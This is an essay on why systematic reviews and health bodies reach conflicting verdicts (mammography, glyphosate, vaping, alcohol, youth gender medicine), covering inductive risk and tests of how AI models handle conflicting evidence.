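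In *Exploring discrepancies in the findings of 20 systematic reviews*, Khamis, El Moheb and colleagues compared 20 reviews published in 2017. All of them asked whether an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart back into rhythm, reduces deaths among people with one type of weakened heart muscle. Every review team searched after the last of the six relevant trials had come out, so new evidence can't explain the differences in their findings. Yet only seven teams pooled all six trials. Some teams also made mistakes in copying or reporting numbers, used results from different points in time, or obtained extra data from the researchers who ran the trials.

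The teams also chose different measures. Half pooled relative risks, and the others mostly pooled hazard ratios, which take account of when people die, or odds ratios. These measures can give different values for the same data. If 30 of 100 untreated patients and 24 of 100 treated patients die, the relative risk is 0.80 but the odds ratio is 0.74. Despite all this, the standard deviation of the 20 pooled estimates was only 4%, and Khamis and colleagues call it debatable whether the differences matter.

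Larger comparisons have found more serious conflicts. Useem, Brennan and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic Differences between Cochrane and Non-Cochrane Meta-Analyses on the Same Topic*, matched 40 Cochrane reviews on heart disease and circulation with 40 reviews by other teams, each pair covering the same treatment and outcome. The pairs drew on 344 trials, but only 129 of these, or 37.5%, appeared in both reviews of a pair. The results of 15 pairs disagreed in some way:

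- In seven pairs, one result was statistically significant and the other was not.
- In five, the effects pointed in different directions, or one review found an effect and the other found none.
- In three, the effects pointed the same way but one was at least twice as large.

Publication dates explained some of the mismatch in trials, but not all of it in 15 of the 32 pairs that Useem and colleagues could check. In the three pairs with a twofold difference, the review with the larger effect had more citations, 130 against 32. Three pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to judge a review by its citation count.

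A later comparison of 24 matched pairs of Cochrane and non-Cochrane reviews, covering 545 trials, found only one pair with the same pooled effect. The reviewers interpreted the rules for including studies differently in 14 pairs, and only two pairs had the same numbers for the trials that both reviews included. The non-Cochrane reviews reported effects 13% larger on average.

### Rules matter more than arithmetic

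Newer research suggests that reviewers seldom make mistakes in the calculation itself. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tried to recalculate 121 published meta-analyses from the same data. Their results were within 10% of the original in 104 cases and differed by more than that in seven. They lacked the data to recalculate the other ten. None of the recalculated results changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance.

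In a harder test, *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the searches, the selection of studies from full papers, the data collection and the calculations for ten reviews. The researchers repeating the work had not seen the original results. In about half of the database searches, the number of records differed from the original by more than 10%. Eight of the ten meta-analyses differed by more than 10% in the estimate or the width of its confidence interval, but only one gained or lost statistical significance. After the researchers corrected their own mistakes, five still differed by more than 10%, and none differed in direction or statistical significance.

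Ten reviews are a small sample, and Hamilton and colleagues could use only reviews with unusually well-described methods. Still, their results look much more consistent than those of the matched pairs, probably because Hamilton and colleagues followed the original reviewers' rules, whereas the teams in the matched pairs each wrote their own. If so, most serious conflicts come from decisions about what to ask and what to count, and relatively few from careless work.

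This fits the five cases fairly well. The alcohol panels counted different deaths, and the reviewers of hormones for young people found either four studies or 53, depending on how they framed the question. The two estimates from trials of mammography for women in their forties, 0.85 and 0.92, are not much further apart than one would expect the results of two of the defibrillator reviews to be. None of the five disputes seems to come from an arithmetic error.

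But this research covers mostly reviews of trials, and nearly all of it compares only pooled estimates. Three of the five disputes rest mainly on observational or animal studies, which leave reviewers more room for disagreement. Reviewers can also agree on an estimate and draw different conclusions from it. An early study, *Meta-analysis of clinical trials as a scientific discipline. II*, sorted 46 meta-analyses into 20 groups that each covered one therapy. Statistical conclusions differed within ten of the groups, and clinical conclusions differed within 14. In at least four groups, reviewers agreed on the statistics but disagreed about what they meant for patients.

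Guidelines diverge more often. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations about COVID-19 patients with reference recommendations on the same questions. Eight matched in both direction and strength, 28 differed only in strength, and eight gave the opposite advice. The strength comparisons are uncertain because only one of the 44 recommendations explicitly stated its strength. The researchers could not determine why the advice differed because the reference recommendations did not report the judgments behind them.

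Panels often leave out such reasons. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* analyzed 202 recommendations from eight national guidelines and found that 64% of the strong ones rested on low or very low certainty evidence. Most could fit one of the five situations in which GRADE allows this, but no panel said which. The Endocrine Society was therefore following ordinary practice when it didn't name its exception. Panels also poorly document the step where two of the five disputes mainly arise.

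### The argument from inductive risk

Two panels can share an estimate, and share their doubts about it, and still disagree over whether to announce a conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values must enter at this point, however careful the scientists are. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
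2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. An inspector should demand far more evidence before passing the drug.

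The third premise has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the harm of accepting it if it is false. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* times the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting is the better choice when

*p* > harm of false acceptance ÷ (harm of false acceptance + harm of false rejection)

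If passing a lethal drug is 99 times as bad as scrapping a safe one, the inspector needs to be more than 99% sure that the drug is safe before passing it. For belt buckles, more than 50% is enough if passing a faulty one is as bad as scrapping a good one.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take this risk well before they reach a conclusion. They take it when they choose a level of statistical significance, classify doubtful observations, and choose assumptions for interpreting the results. A stricter significance level, for example, produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. A larger study can reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for one two-year cancer study of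 200 rats.

### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a test suggesting that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor thinking of giving it to children needs to be more certain of this than a vet thinking of giving it to monkeys. Both can use a probability, but if a scientist simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the declaration will be wrong for one of them.

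This model is attractive for health bodies because their readers also differ in what they have at stake. Rudner had anticipated it and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% still accepts a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 70%. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He seems right about this, since someone can offer 70% as a best estimate without treating it as settled. But he admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and would be hard to put into practice.

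Douglas's answer is stronger. Before scientists calculate a probability, they choose a method, classify the doubtful observations and adopt background assumptions. The person who receives the number usually doesn't see those choices, so can't correct for the values behind them. A doctor who learns that the vaccine is 95% likely to be safe may not know that the laboratory discarded two ambiguous samples.

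A defender of Jeffrey can reply that scientists could carry these earlier uncertainties through to the final figure. When they can't measure an uncertainty, they could report two results, such as one that counts every doubtful growth as cancer and one that counts none. This would reveal much of what Douglas worries about, but studies contain dozens of such choices, and someone has to decide which are worth reporting both ways.

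Isaac Levi offered a different defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* summarises. Levi argued that scientists commit to their profession's standards when they join it, such as treating a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so they need not weigh the consequences of error each time. This moves the value judgment to whoever set the standard. His defence also works only if the standard leaves little room for interpretation, but IARC and ECHA reached opposite verdicts on glyphosate under very similar definitions of "sufficient" evidence.

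Health bodies also can't simply report a probability, because their rules require a coarser category. GRADE has four certainty ratings, and IARC has a short list of groups. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) renews the defence of Rudner, partly by appealing to the form in which scientists have to report their results. A panel undecided between "low" and "moderate" has to risk either overstating or understating the evidence. Jeffrey's advice is still useful wherever a body can publish its estimates and intervals beside its verdict, as the Canadian panel did.

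### Applying the argument to a decision threshold

The Canadian panel's threshold for breast cancer deaths involves two value judgments. The panel had to decide how many averted deaths would make screening worthwhile, and it would have had to do so even if it had known the effect exactly. Since it didn't, it also had to decide how sure it should be that the benefit passed the threshold, and inductive risk concerns only this second judgment.

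For women in their forties, the estimated benefit is below the threshold of 0.5 deaths prevented per 1,000 in the trials and above it in the cohort studies. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 40% chance that the benefit is above 0.5. If it considers needless false alarms and overdiagnosis just as bad as missing that benefit, it should conclude that screening is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% sure of the benefit, so 40% is not enough. If it considers missing the benefit twice as bad, the required probability falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, and 40% is enough. The US and Canadian panels published no such probabilities, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement arose this way.

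Plutynski (2017), in *Safe, or Sorry?*, calls precaution in cancer screening "a double-edged sword", because early diagnosis has clear benefits but also leads to overdiagnosis. A rule of caution therefore won't settle the disagreement, since a panel still has to decide whether to guard more against missed diagnoses or overdiagnosis.

### Applying it to a cancer classification

Douglas's main example closely resembles the dispute over glyphosate. In 1978 scientists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, first for that study, then in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and then in 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about how to classify some growths and resorted to majority votes.

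A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth a cancer risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to needlessly strict rules, while one who calls none of them cancer risks leaving the public exposed. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly between dosed and undosed rats, but it couldn't here because the high-dose livers were visibly damaged.

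IARC and EFSA faced a similar choice over the mouse kidney tumours. A body that accepts a significant trend across all the groups will catch more real carcinogens than one that also requires a significant difference between two groups, but it will wrongly flag more harmless chemicals. The two bodies may also have different reasons to fear each error. Under its rules, quoted in *Conflicting views on the potential carcinogenicity of glyphosate*, IARC should identify hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels", because new uses could bring higher exposures. An IARC classification doesn't ban anything by itself, but a pesticide that EU regulators place in category 1A or 1B normally can't stay on the market, so a false alarm there has more serious consequences. The legal scholar Paskalev (2020) argues from the details of the two assessments that their legal settings shaped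 the science.

In the comparison of 53 pesticides, the EU was stricter than IARC slightly more often than the reverse. If the prospect of a ban generally made European regulators demand more proof, IARC would usually be the stricter body, so the comparison offers no sign of such a tendency. Inductive risk could still have affected the verdicts on glyphosate.

### Who sits on the panel

If verdicts depend partly on values, they may also depend on who is on the panel. The panel on the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline voted ten to four in the drug's favour. If someone drew panels of seven at random from those 14 voters, only about 1 in 29 would have a majority against the drug. But real panels are not drawn at random, since professional societies choose experts from their own field and governments may choose people whose views they already know.

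The five cases contain some evidence that profession affects recommendations. In the 2016 survey of American doctors, gynaecologists were the most likely to recommend mammograms, although all the doctors had access to the same guidelines. But the survey measured what individual doctors did, not how panels vote. Professions also differ in experience as well as in interest.

Sponsors could matter too. The paper industry, whose mills faced rules on dioxin, requested the 1990 reading of the dioxin slides. That reading made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules afterwards. However, in the 1980s pathologists had adopted a new system for classifying rat liver growths, which may explain the lower estimate better than the sponsor's influence does.

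Critics of IARC raised a similar concern about Christopher Portier, who took part in its glyphosate meeting and had links with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. According to Alberta Farmer Express' *Scientists take sides*, he told Reuters that this had "the appearance of being a conflict of interest" but was not a real one, because he did no work for the group on pesticides. IARC replied that he had attended as an invited specialist, who may not draft text or take part in the evaluation. He could have influenced the decision only through the 17 experts who made it. The regulators' doubts can hardly come from the membership of one panel, because separate panels at EFSA, at ECHA and at the WHO and FAO were all less convinced by the animal evidence than IARC.

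Readers often can't check for conflicts of interest. The COVID-19 guidelines had a median score of 0% for editorial independence on the AGREE II checklist. A score that low may mean only that a panel didn't report its members' interests, not that those interests affected its advice.

The US Preventive Services Task Force may soon provide an imperfect test of whether panel members' professional backgrounds affect their conclusions, because its new members could grade breast screening again from largely the same trials. But the health secretary chose those members, so if the grade changes, it will be hard to separate the effect of their backgrounds from that of politics. A better test would be to give the same evidence summary to several panels with different mixes of specialists and compare their votes.

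## What AI systems say when authorities disagree

An AI system's answer to a disputed health question depends partly on its developer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. Researchers have tested how models handle conflicting documents and whether they reach the same conclusions as systematic reviewers from the same studies. In these tests, models often presented only one side of a disagreement or sounded surer than the evidence allowed.

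### OpenAI's rules on contested questions

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

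Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask a model for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what they seem to want to hear. For example, it shouldn't tell a worried gardener only about IARC's verdict on glyphosate and a farmer only about EFSA's. Models will often have enough information about users to tailor answers this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that new sections explain how to use past chats and memories as context.

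An earlier version, from 2025, was more specific about sources. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes that version's aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". A model following this rule would report both the US panel's advice and the College of Physicians' on mammograms for women in their forties. It would still have to judge which other viewpoints are significant. Canada's draft guideline contains some of the clearest published figures on the trade-off, but the panel that wrote it no longer exists, so models could reasonably differ on whether to include it.

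On health, OpenAI (2025, 27 October version) promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a harmful mistake. To reduce the damage from such mistakes, it recommends that models express uncertainty and give users what they need to make their own decisions.

The same document ranks five levels of authority, but the ranking covers whose instructions a model should follow, so it doesn't help a model choose between the WHO and Public Health England. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the instructions of developers who build products on its models, users' requests, and weak defaults. Instructions on a web page that a model finds have no authority by default, whether the page comes from the WHO or a blog.

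Developers have a lot of influence over which health body a user hears about. A clinic in England could build an app that answers from NHS guidance, and an American insurer could build one that answers from the US panel's grades. OpenAI notes that users may not know what instructions a developer has given. Two patients could therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers, without knowing that a developer had chosen the source.

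A user's location should have less influence than a developer's instructions. OpenAI says localisation in its own consumer products should never override any principle above the weakest level, except to comply with the law. The objectivity default appears to rank above that level, because only an explicit request can override it. If so, ChatGPT can begin with Canadian advice for a Canadian user, but it shouldn't present the evidence less objectively because of her location.

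OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a further change in August that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is useful when someone asks why the Cass Review discarded 98% of the evidence, which it did not do. A question that begins "Since glyphosate causes cancer" is harder to classify, because IARC considers the premise probably true and EFSA considers it unlikely.

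The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disagreements between health bodies are difficult cases. To be objective about mammograms, a model could list four recommendations, or it could explain that the bodies mostly accept similar numbers but weigh false alarms differently. The explanation is much more informative, but a general rule of objectivity doesn't clearly require it.

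Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. The rules therefore describe how the company wants its models to behave, and only tests can show whether they do.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Mowshowitz describes it as the official version of what people had been calling Claude's "soul document" and notes that Anthropic can revise it. He contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

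When health bodies disagree, it is easier to check whether a model has followed a rule, such as naming every major body with a different verdict, than whether it has used good judgment. But good judgment may work better in cases that nobody foresaw, such as a government replacing a panel's members while keeping its name.

Anthropic also has more detailed guidelines, including some on medical advice. An article quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* objects that it is unclear what sources these guidelines draw from, or which takes priority when they conflict. If an AI system defers to medical authorities and its developer's guidelines favour certain ones, users can't judge how much an answer depends on that choice unless they know which ones.

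### Tests with conflicting documents

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, tested how models respond when a web search returns documents that disagree. They collected 458 questions on subjects ranging from the origin of the hot dog to whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. They gave the models an average of about nine search results per question.

Two annotators with linguistic training independently decided how the results for each question were related, and a third reviewed their decisions. The most important distinction was whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. If so, the documents were complementary, and a good response would combine them without presenting a debate. If not, the researchers distinguished real disagreements from those caused by outdated or wrong documents.

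The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, gave the expected kind of response when it could reason before answering. In the "ordinary prompt" column, the model received only the question and the documents, with instructions to cite them. In the next column, it first had to identify the kind of conflict. In the last column, the researchers told it the kind of conflict.

| How the documents relate | Questions | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies first | Model knows the type |
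| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They agree | 161 | A direct answer | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| They are complementary | 115 | A combined answer | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Some are outdated or wrong | 67 | The correct, current answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| They really disagree | 115 | A neutral summary of the debate | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini neutrally summarised only about a third of the real disagreements. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of its unsuccessful responses to all kinds of question. In those where the documents disagreed, the model either gave a single viewpoint or mentioned several but strongly favoured one.

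Most of these failures did not involve made-up claims. On average, the search results supported about 96% of the factual sentences in Gemini's responses. An answer can therefore be accurate and well cited but still leave the user unaware of a disagreement. If a 43-year-old woman reads that the College of Physicians recommends discussing mammograms with her doctor, and the answer links to the guideline, she has no reason to suspect that the US panel advises her to have them.

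Asking the model to classify the conflict first doubled its success on real disagreements but made it slightly worse when the documents agreed. By the figures in the table, it handled about 43 more disagreements as expected and about 6 fewer questions without a conflict. The researchers had chosen questions likely to produce conflicts, so the balance would be less favourable in everyday use. If both kinds of failure are equally bad, the extra step would still be worthwhile unless questions without a conflict outnumbered real disagreements by more than ten to one.

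The classification is difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model at this task, identified the right category 65.3% of the time, and GPT-4o managed 59.2%. Disputes between health bodies are easy to misclassify. Public Health England and the WHO reached largely complementary conclusions about how harmful vaping is, because Public Health England compared it with smoking and the WHO compared it with using neither product. IARC and EFSA, however, actually disagree about glyphosate.

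Advice on mammograms is especially easy to misclassify because it includes both outdated advice and a current disagreement. In 2024, the US panel replaced its 2016 advice for women in their forties. The College's 2026 advice is newer, but it comes from another body and doesn't replace the panel's. If a model treated it as an update, it would follow the usual rule of preferring the newest source and report only the College's view.

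The percentages are approximate because a model judged whether each response was the expected kind, and its judgments were 89% accurate against human judgments on 100 examples. The test also used ordinary web pages, so models might do better with guidelines that clearly state their conclusions. They might equally do worse, since two guidelines can use the same evidence and vocabulary but differ on a threshold that neither summary includes.

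### Tests against systematic reviews

An AI system could avoid choosing between health bodies by reading the studies itself. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested how well models do this. They turned each of 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024 into a question, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does. They then gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, as full papers where freely available and as abstracts otherwise.

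The models had to choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant Cochrane's reviewers had analysed the results but couldn't draw a definite conclusion. "Insufficient data" meant they had too little data to analyse.

DeepSeek V3 matched Cochrane most often, on 62.4% of questions (confidence interval 56.4 to 68.5). GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4% (54.3 to 66.5), so the test can't show which is better. Random guessing would match on about 20%. Models trained on medical material did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage.

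The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they usually chose a more definite answer that seemed plausible. They also matched Cochrane less often when Cochrane rated the evidence as less certain. Polzak and colleagues used a longer prompt to have the models consider each study's design and grade its evidence, but the models still gave weak studies too much weight.

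This is a good argument for deference, at least with the models they tested. A model that took the before-and-after studies at face value would probably conclude that puberty blockers work, because those studies reported better mental health on the drugs. The McMaster reviewers, however, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A model's own reading would have been least reliable in disputes that involve weak evidence.

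DeepSeek V3 matched Cochrane on 92% of questions when every study pointed to Cochrane's answer, but on only 41% when none did. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems for Polzak and colleagues' interpretation that models don't evaluate studies critically, because the researchers used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study pointed to. A model that gives Cochrane's answer after reading each study separately will tend to give the same answer after reading them together.

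The sample also leaves out large and complicated bodies of research, because the researchers chose reviews with 12 or fewer included references. That limit would have excluded Cochrane's latest review of vaping, which includes 80 trials.

Both tests date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The tests show which mistakes to look for, but their scores are poor estimates of how often current models make them.

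### Tests with one correct answer

Polzak and colleagues count Cochrane's conclusion as the only correct answer. This lets a computer score thousands of responses, but it treats every disagreement with Cochrane as a mistake by the model. They describe a similar test by other researchers, HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims that relies on analyses by a single fact-checking site, Medizin Transparent.

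Competent human reviewers would also lose marks under this system. In 12 of the 40 pairs of reviews that Useem and colleagues compared, Cochrane and the other team disagreed about whether an effect existed, its direction or its statistical significance, so many of the other teams' conclusions would have counted as wrong. The problem should be smaller in the 2025 test, because the models received the same studies as Cochrane's reviewers, while the paired reviews often used different ones.

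Even identical results can have two defensible answers. Suppose a model is tested on whether breast cancer deaths among women in their fifties are higher, lower or the same with screening. The Canadian panel's wording for a single estimate supports "the same" under one of its decision thresholds and "lower" under the other. If the question doesn't state the threshold, the model can't determine which one the examiner used.

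Questions about what to do are even harder to score. A test based on the US panel's advice would penalise a model for telling a 43-year-old to discuss mammograms with her doctor, while a test based on the College's guideline would penalise it for telling her to have a mammogram every two years. If each test accepted only an exact match, a model that accurately reported both positions would fail both. Training a model to score well on either test would also train it to leave out the other body's advice.

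Cattan and colleagues avoid this problem by expecting a neutral summary whenever documents disagree, but their method can penalise a model for saying that one side has better evidence. Suppose a search returned Cochrane's finding that nicotine vapes help more people quit smoking than patches do, along with opinion articles denying it. If the annotators classed this as a real disagreement, a model that pointed out the high certainty of the trial evidence could be marked down for bias.

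The answer "Reviewers disagree about this" could therefore be expected in one test and wrong in the other, even on the same question. A fairer test would accept any verdict that a recognised body has published, provided that the model attributes it correctly. It would separately score whether the model mentioned the other bodies and explained why they differ. Specialists would have to prepare the list of acceptable verdicts and update it, because a new guideline can make a previously complete answer incomplete.

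### Which health body a model follows

Neither test shows which health body a model follows by default. Cattan and colleagues didn't sort their documents by the authority of the publisher, and Polzak and colleagues gave their models only studies. The question matters more now that developers are building specialized medical tools. Releasebot reports that on 24 November 2026, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find.

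Such an index could make answers more reliable by excluding poor sources, but it also adds another point at which one side of a disagreement can be lost. If it included the US panel's breast screening guideline but not the College's, a model that relied on it would give only the panel's recommendation, even if its developer wanted it to be objective.

Researchers could measure a model's default with a fairly small test. They could ask about each of the five disputes in this set as a user from the United States, Canada, Britain or Germany, using three wordings (one neutral and one leaning towards each side). Repeating each combination 20 times would produce 5 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 1,200 answers per model. For each answer, they would record which body appears first, whether the others appear, and the reason given for the difference.

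Twenty repeats would detect only large effects. If a model mentioned a second body in half of its answers to one version of a question, the confidence interval would run from about 28% to 72%. Combining the three wordings for each country would narrow it to 37–63%. The researchers would also need to repeat the test after major updates, and to run it with and without web search, because a model answering from memory may not know of a guideline published after its training.

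If a model follows OpenAI's objectivity rule, rewording a question should have little effect on its answer. Differences based on the user's location are harder to interpret. A Canadian and an American may need different information about who will pay for a mammogram, and each has a good reason to hear local advice first. But whether glyphosate causes cancer in people doesn't depend on where they live. If a model told Americans that a link was unlikely and gave Germans IARC's verdict, it would be presenting a scientific disagreement as a difference between countries.

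## Which verdict a deferring AI system should report

An AI system told to "defer to the experts" can't do so until somebody decides which experts, and that decision can determine the answer. A 43-year-old woman who asks about mammograms will get different advice depending on whether the developer chose the US Preventive Services Task Force or the American College of Physicians, even though the system would be deferring to experts in both cases.

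A deferring system therefore needs a rule for choosing between health bodies. The rule can't be "follow the body that read the studies correctly", because the system would have to judge the studies itself to apply it.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

People face the same difficulty when specialists contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a *novice*, someone who doesn't trust her own opinions on a subject, can have good reasons to believe one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

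- the arguments the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their competence, including formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can seldom check an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks a novice can learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. An AI system can follow such a debate better than most novices because it can read every report and reply. In these disputes, though, both sides have usually replied. Staff at EFSA published a detailed defence against IARC, and Portier and others answered the regulators. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

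Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Evidence of interests is most useful when only one side has something to gain, but in the disputes over youth gender medicine and glyphosate, people on both sides have had a stake in the outcome.

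Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. People who couldn't predict an eclipse themselves can still check an astronomer's prediction on the day. The public can rarely check health bodies' claims this way. For example, nobody can see which women were saved by screening. The nearest example of a checkable claim in the five disputes is Public Health England's early view that vapes help smokers quit, which later trials supported. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a body that readily endorses treatments will be right about the ones that work.

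*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, points out that the alternative is for novices to assess the issue themselves, which it calls "extremely unpromising" because experts are better trained. That was a fair description of the AI models from 2025 that gave weak studies too much weight, but it may not be true of later models.

### Five rules and five users

Developers could turn some of this evidence into a fixed rule. The table applies five possible rules to one user in each dispute. Scores on a common scale are hard to find for most of these health bodies, so the second column partly reflects which bodies used systematic reviews and rated the certainty of the evidence.

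| User's question | Highest-scoring method | Newest review | National body | Majority of bodies | Best-matched question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American woman, 43: should I start mammograms? | No clear winner | College of Physicians: discuss it | US panel: yes | Three for routine screening, three against | No clear winner |
| English smoker: would a vape help me quit? | Cochrane: yes | Cochrane: yes | NHS: yes | Yes | Cochrane: yes |
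| American parent: would puberty blockers help my 14-year-old? | Sweden, on York's scores: only in research or exceptional cases | Several recent reviews, which disagree | HHS: strongly critical | Three documents for access, three for restriction | McMaster: very low certainty |
| American woman, three drinks a week: is this shortening my life? | Perhaps the National Academies: probably not | Federal panel's final version: no net protection | Dietary guidelines: drink less | One panel each way | Federal panel's draft: 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 (30 fewer to 11 more) |
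| German gardener: can glyphosate cause cancer? | Depends on how a scorer treats unpublished studies | ECHA: criteria not met | EU regulators: unlikely | Unlikely | IARC and ECHA, which disagree |

Only the smoker gets the same answer from every rule. For the others, a developer who knew the table could choose whichever rule gives the answer they prefer.

An AI system could defer to the health body whose method appraisers score highest. Appraisers can judge how a panel worked without judging its conclusion, but they can also disagree with each other, as they did in youth gender medicine about both the guidelines and the York reviews. A system using this rule therefore still has to choose between authorities that disagree.

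The newest review can include studies that older ones missed, and its date is hard to dispute. Reviews should be compared by the date of their literature search, since publication can come years later. The German guideline on gender medicine appeared in 2025, but its systematic search stopped after 2019. Even a later search helps only if there are new studies to find. The College's advice on mammograms is newer than the US panel's, but no new trial comparing screening with no screening appeared between the two.

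Choosing the verdict that matches the user's question works very well for e-cigarettes, where a smoker and a non-smoker need different comparisons. It fails for glyphosate, because IARC and ECHA gave opposite answers to the same question. A closely matching verdict can also rest on too little evidence, as with NHS England's review of oestrogen alone, which included four studies.

Researchers sometimes combine such rules in a fixed order. *Evidence-based medical procedures to optimise caesarean outcomes* preferred reviews of caesarean patients to reviews of abdominal surgery in general. It then preferred a Cochrane review unless another review's search was at least 24 months more recent. Between two non-Cochrane reviews with similar search dates, it preferred the higher GRADE rating, and then the higher score on AMSTAR 2, a quality checklist for systematic reviews.

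Writing down the order of the rules beforehand stops anyone from choosing a rule after seeing the results. But preferring the higher GRADE rating favours the more confident reviewers, who may just have set an easier threshold. In the hip-fracture example, this tie-break would pick Panel A over Panel B for that reason alone.

### The Jadad procedure

The best-known procedure of this kind comes from a 1997 article by Jadad, Cook and Browman. It is for choosing between meta-analyses of randomised trials:

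1. If the reviews ask different questions, choose the one closest to your own and stop.
2. If they ask the same question and include the same trials, choose the review of higher quality. If their quality is equal, compare how the reviewers extracted and combined the data.
3. If they include different trials but have the same selection criteria, compare how they searched and how they applied the criteria.
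4. If the selection criteria differ too, compare publication status, the quality of the trials, language restrictions and whether the reviewers analysed individual patients' data.

*How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?* (Lunny and colleagues, 2022) repeated 21 published uses of the procedure. One researcher deleted the original authors' choices from the papers so that the others couldn't see them. The team chose differently in 13 of the 21 attempts, including six where they made the final decision at the same step as the original authors. The disagreement came partly from the procedure's wording. Some authors took "publication status" to mean how recent a review was, while Lunny and colleagues took it to mean whether the review included unpublished trials.

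The different choices often made little practical difference. In 18 of the 21 attempts, the effect pointed in the same direction whichever choice the researchers followed. Most of the papers were about bones and joints, so the proportion might differ in other fields.

The replication also exposed a flaw in the design. Users compare the quality of reviews only if the reviews include the same trials, which never happened in the 21 papers. Lunny and colleagues advise people to choose the review that best matches their question, has the most recent search, includes the most trials and has the lowest risk of bias. This advice is sensible but doesn't rank the criteria. For a question about oestrogen alone, NHS England's review is newer and a closer match, but York's is much more comprehensive.

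Software might apply such criteria consistently. *Exploring decision-makers' challenges and strategies when selecting multiple systematic reviews* (2024) describes a survey on how practitioners, policymakers and researchers use reviews, and on whether an AI tool could help them choose. *The WISEST AI Project* (Bagheri, Kanjii and colleagues) describes a tool for assessing the quality of reviews and their risk of bias. A reliable version would help a deferring system choose an estimate, but not choose between the US panel's advice on mammograms and the College's, because both panels used the same review.

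### Why bodies are not independent votes

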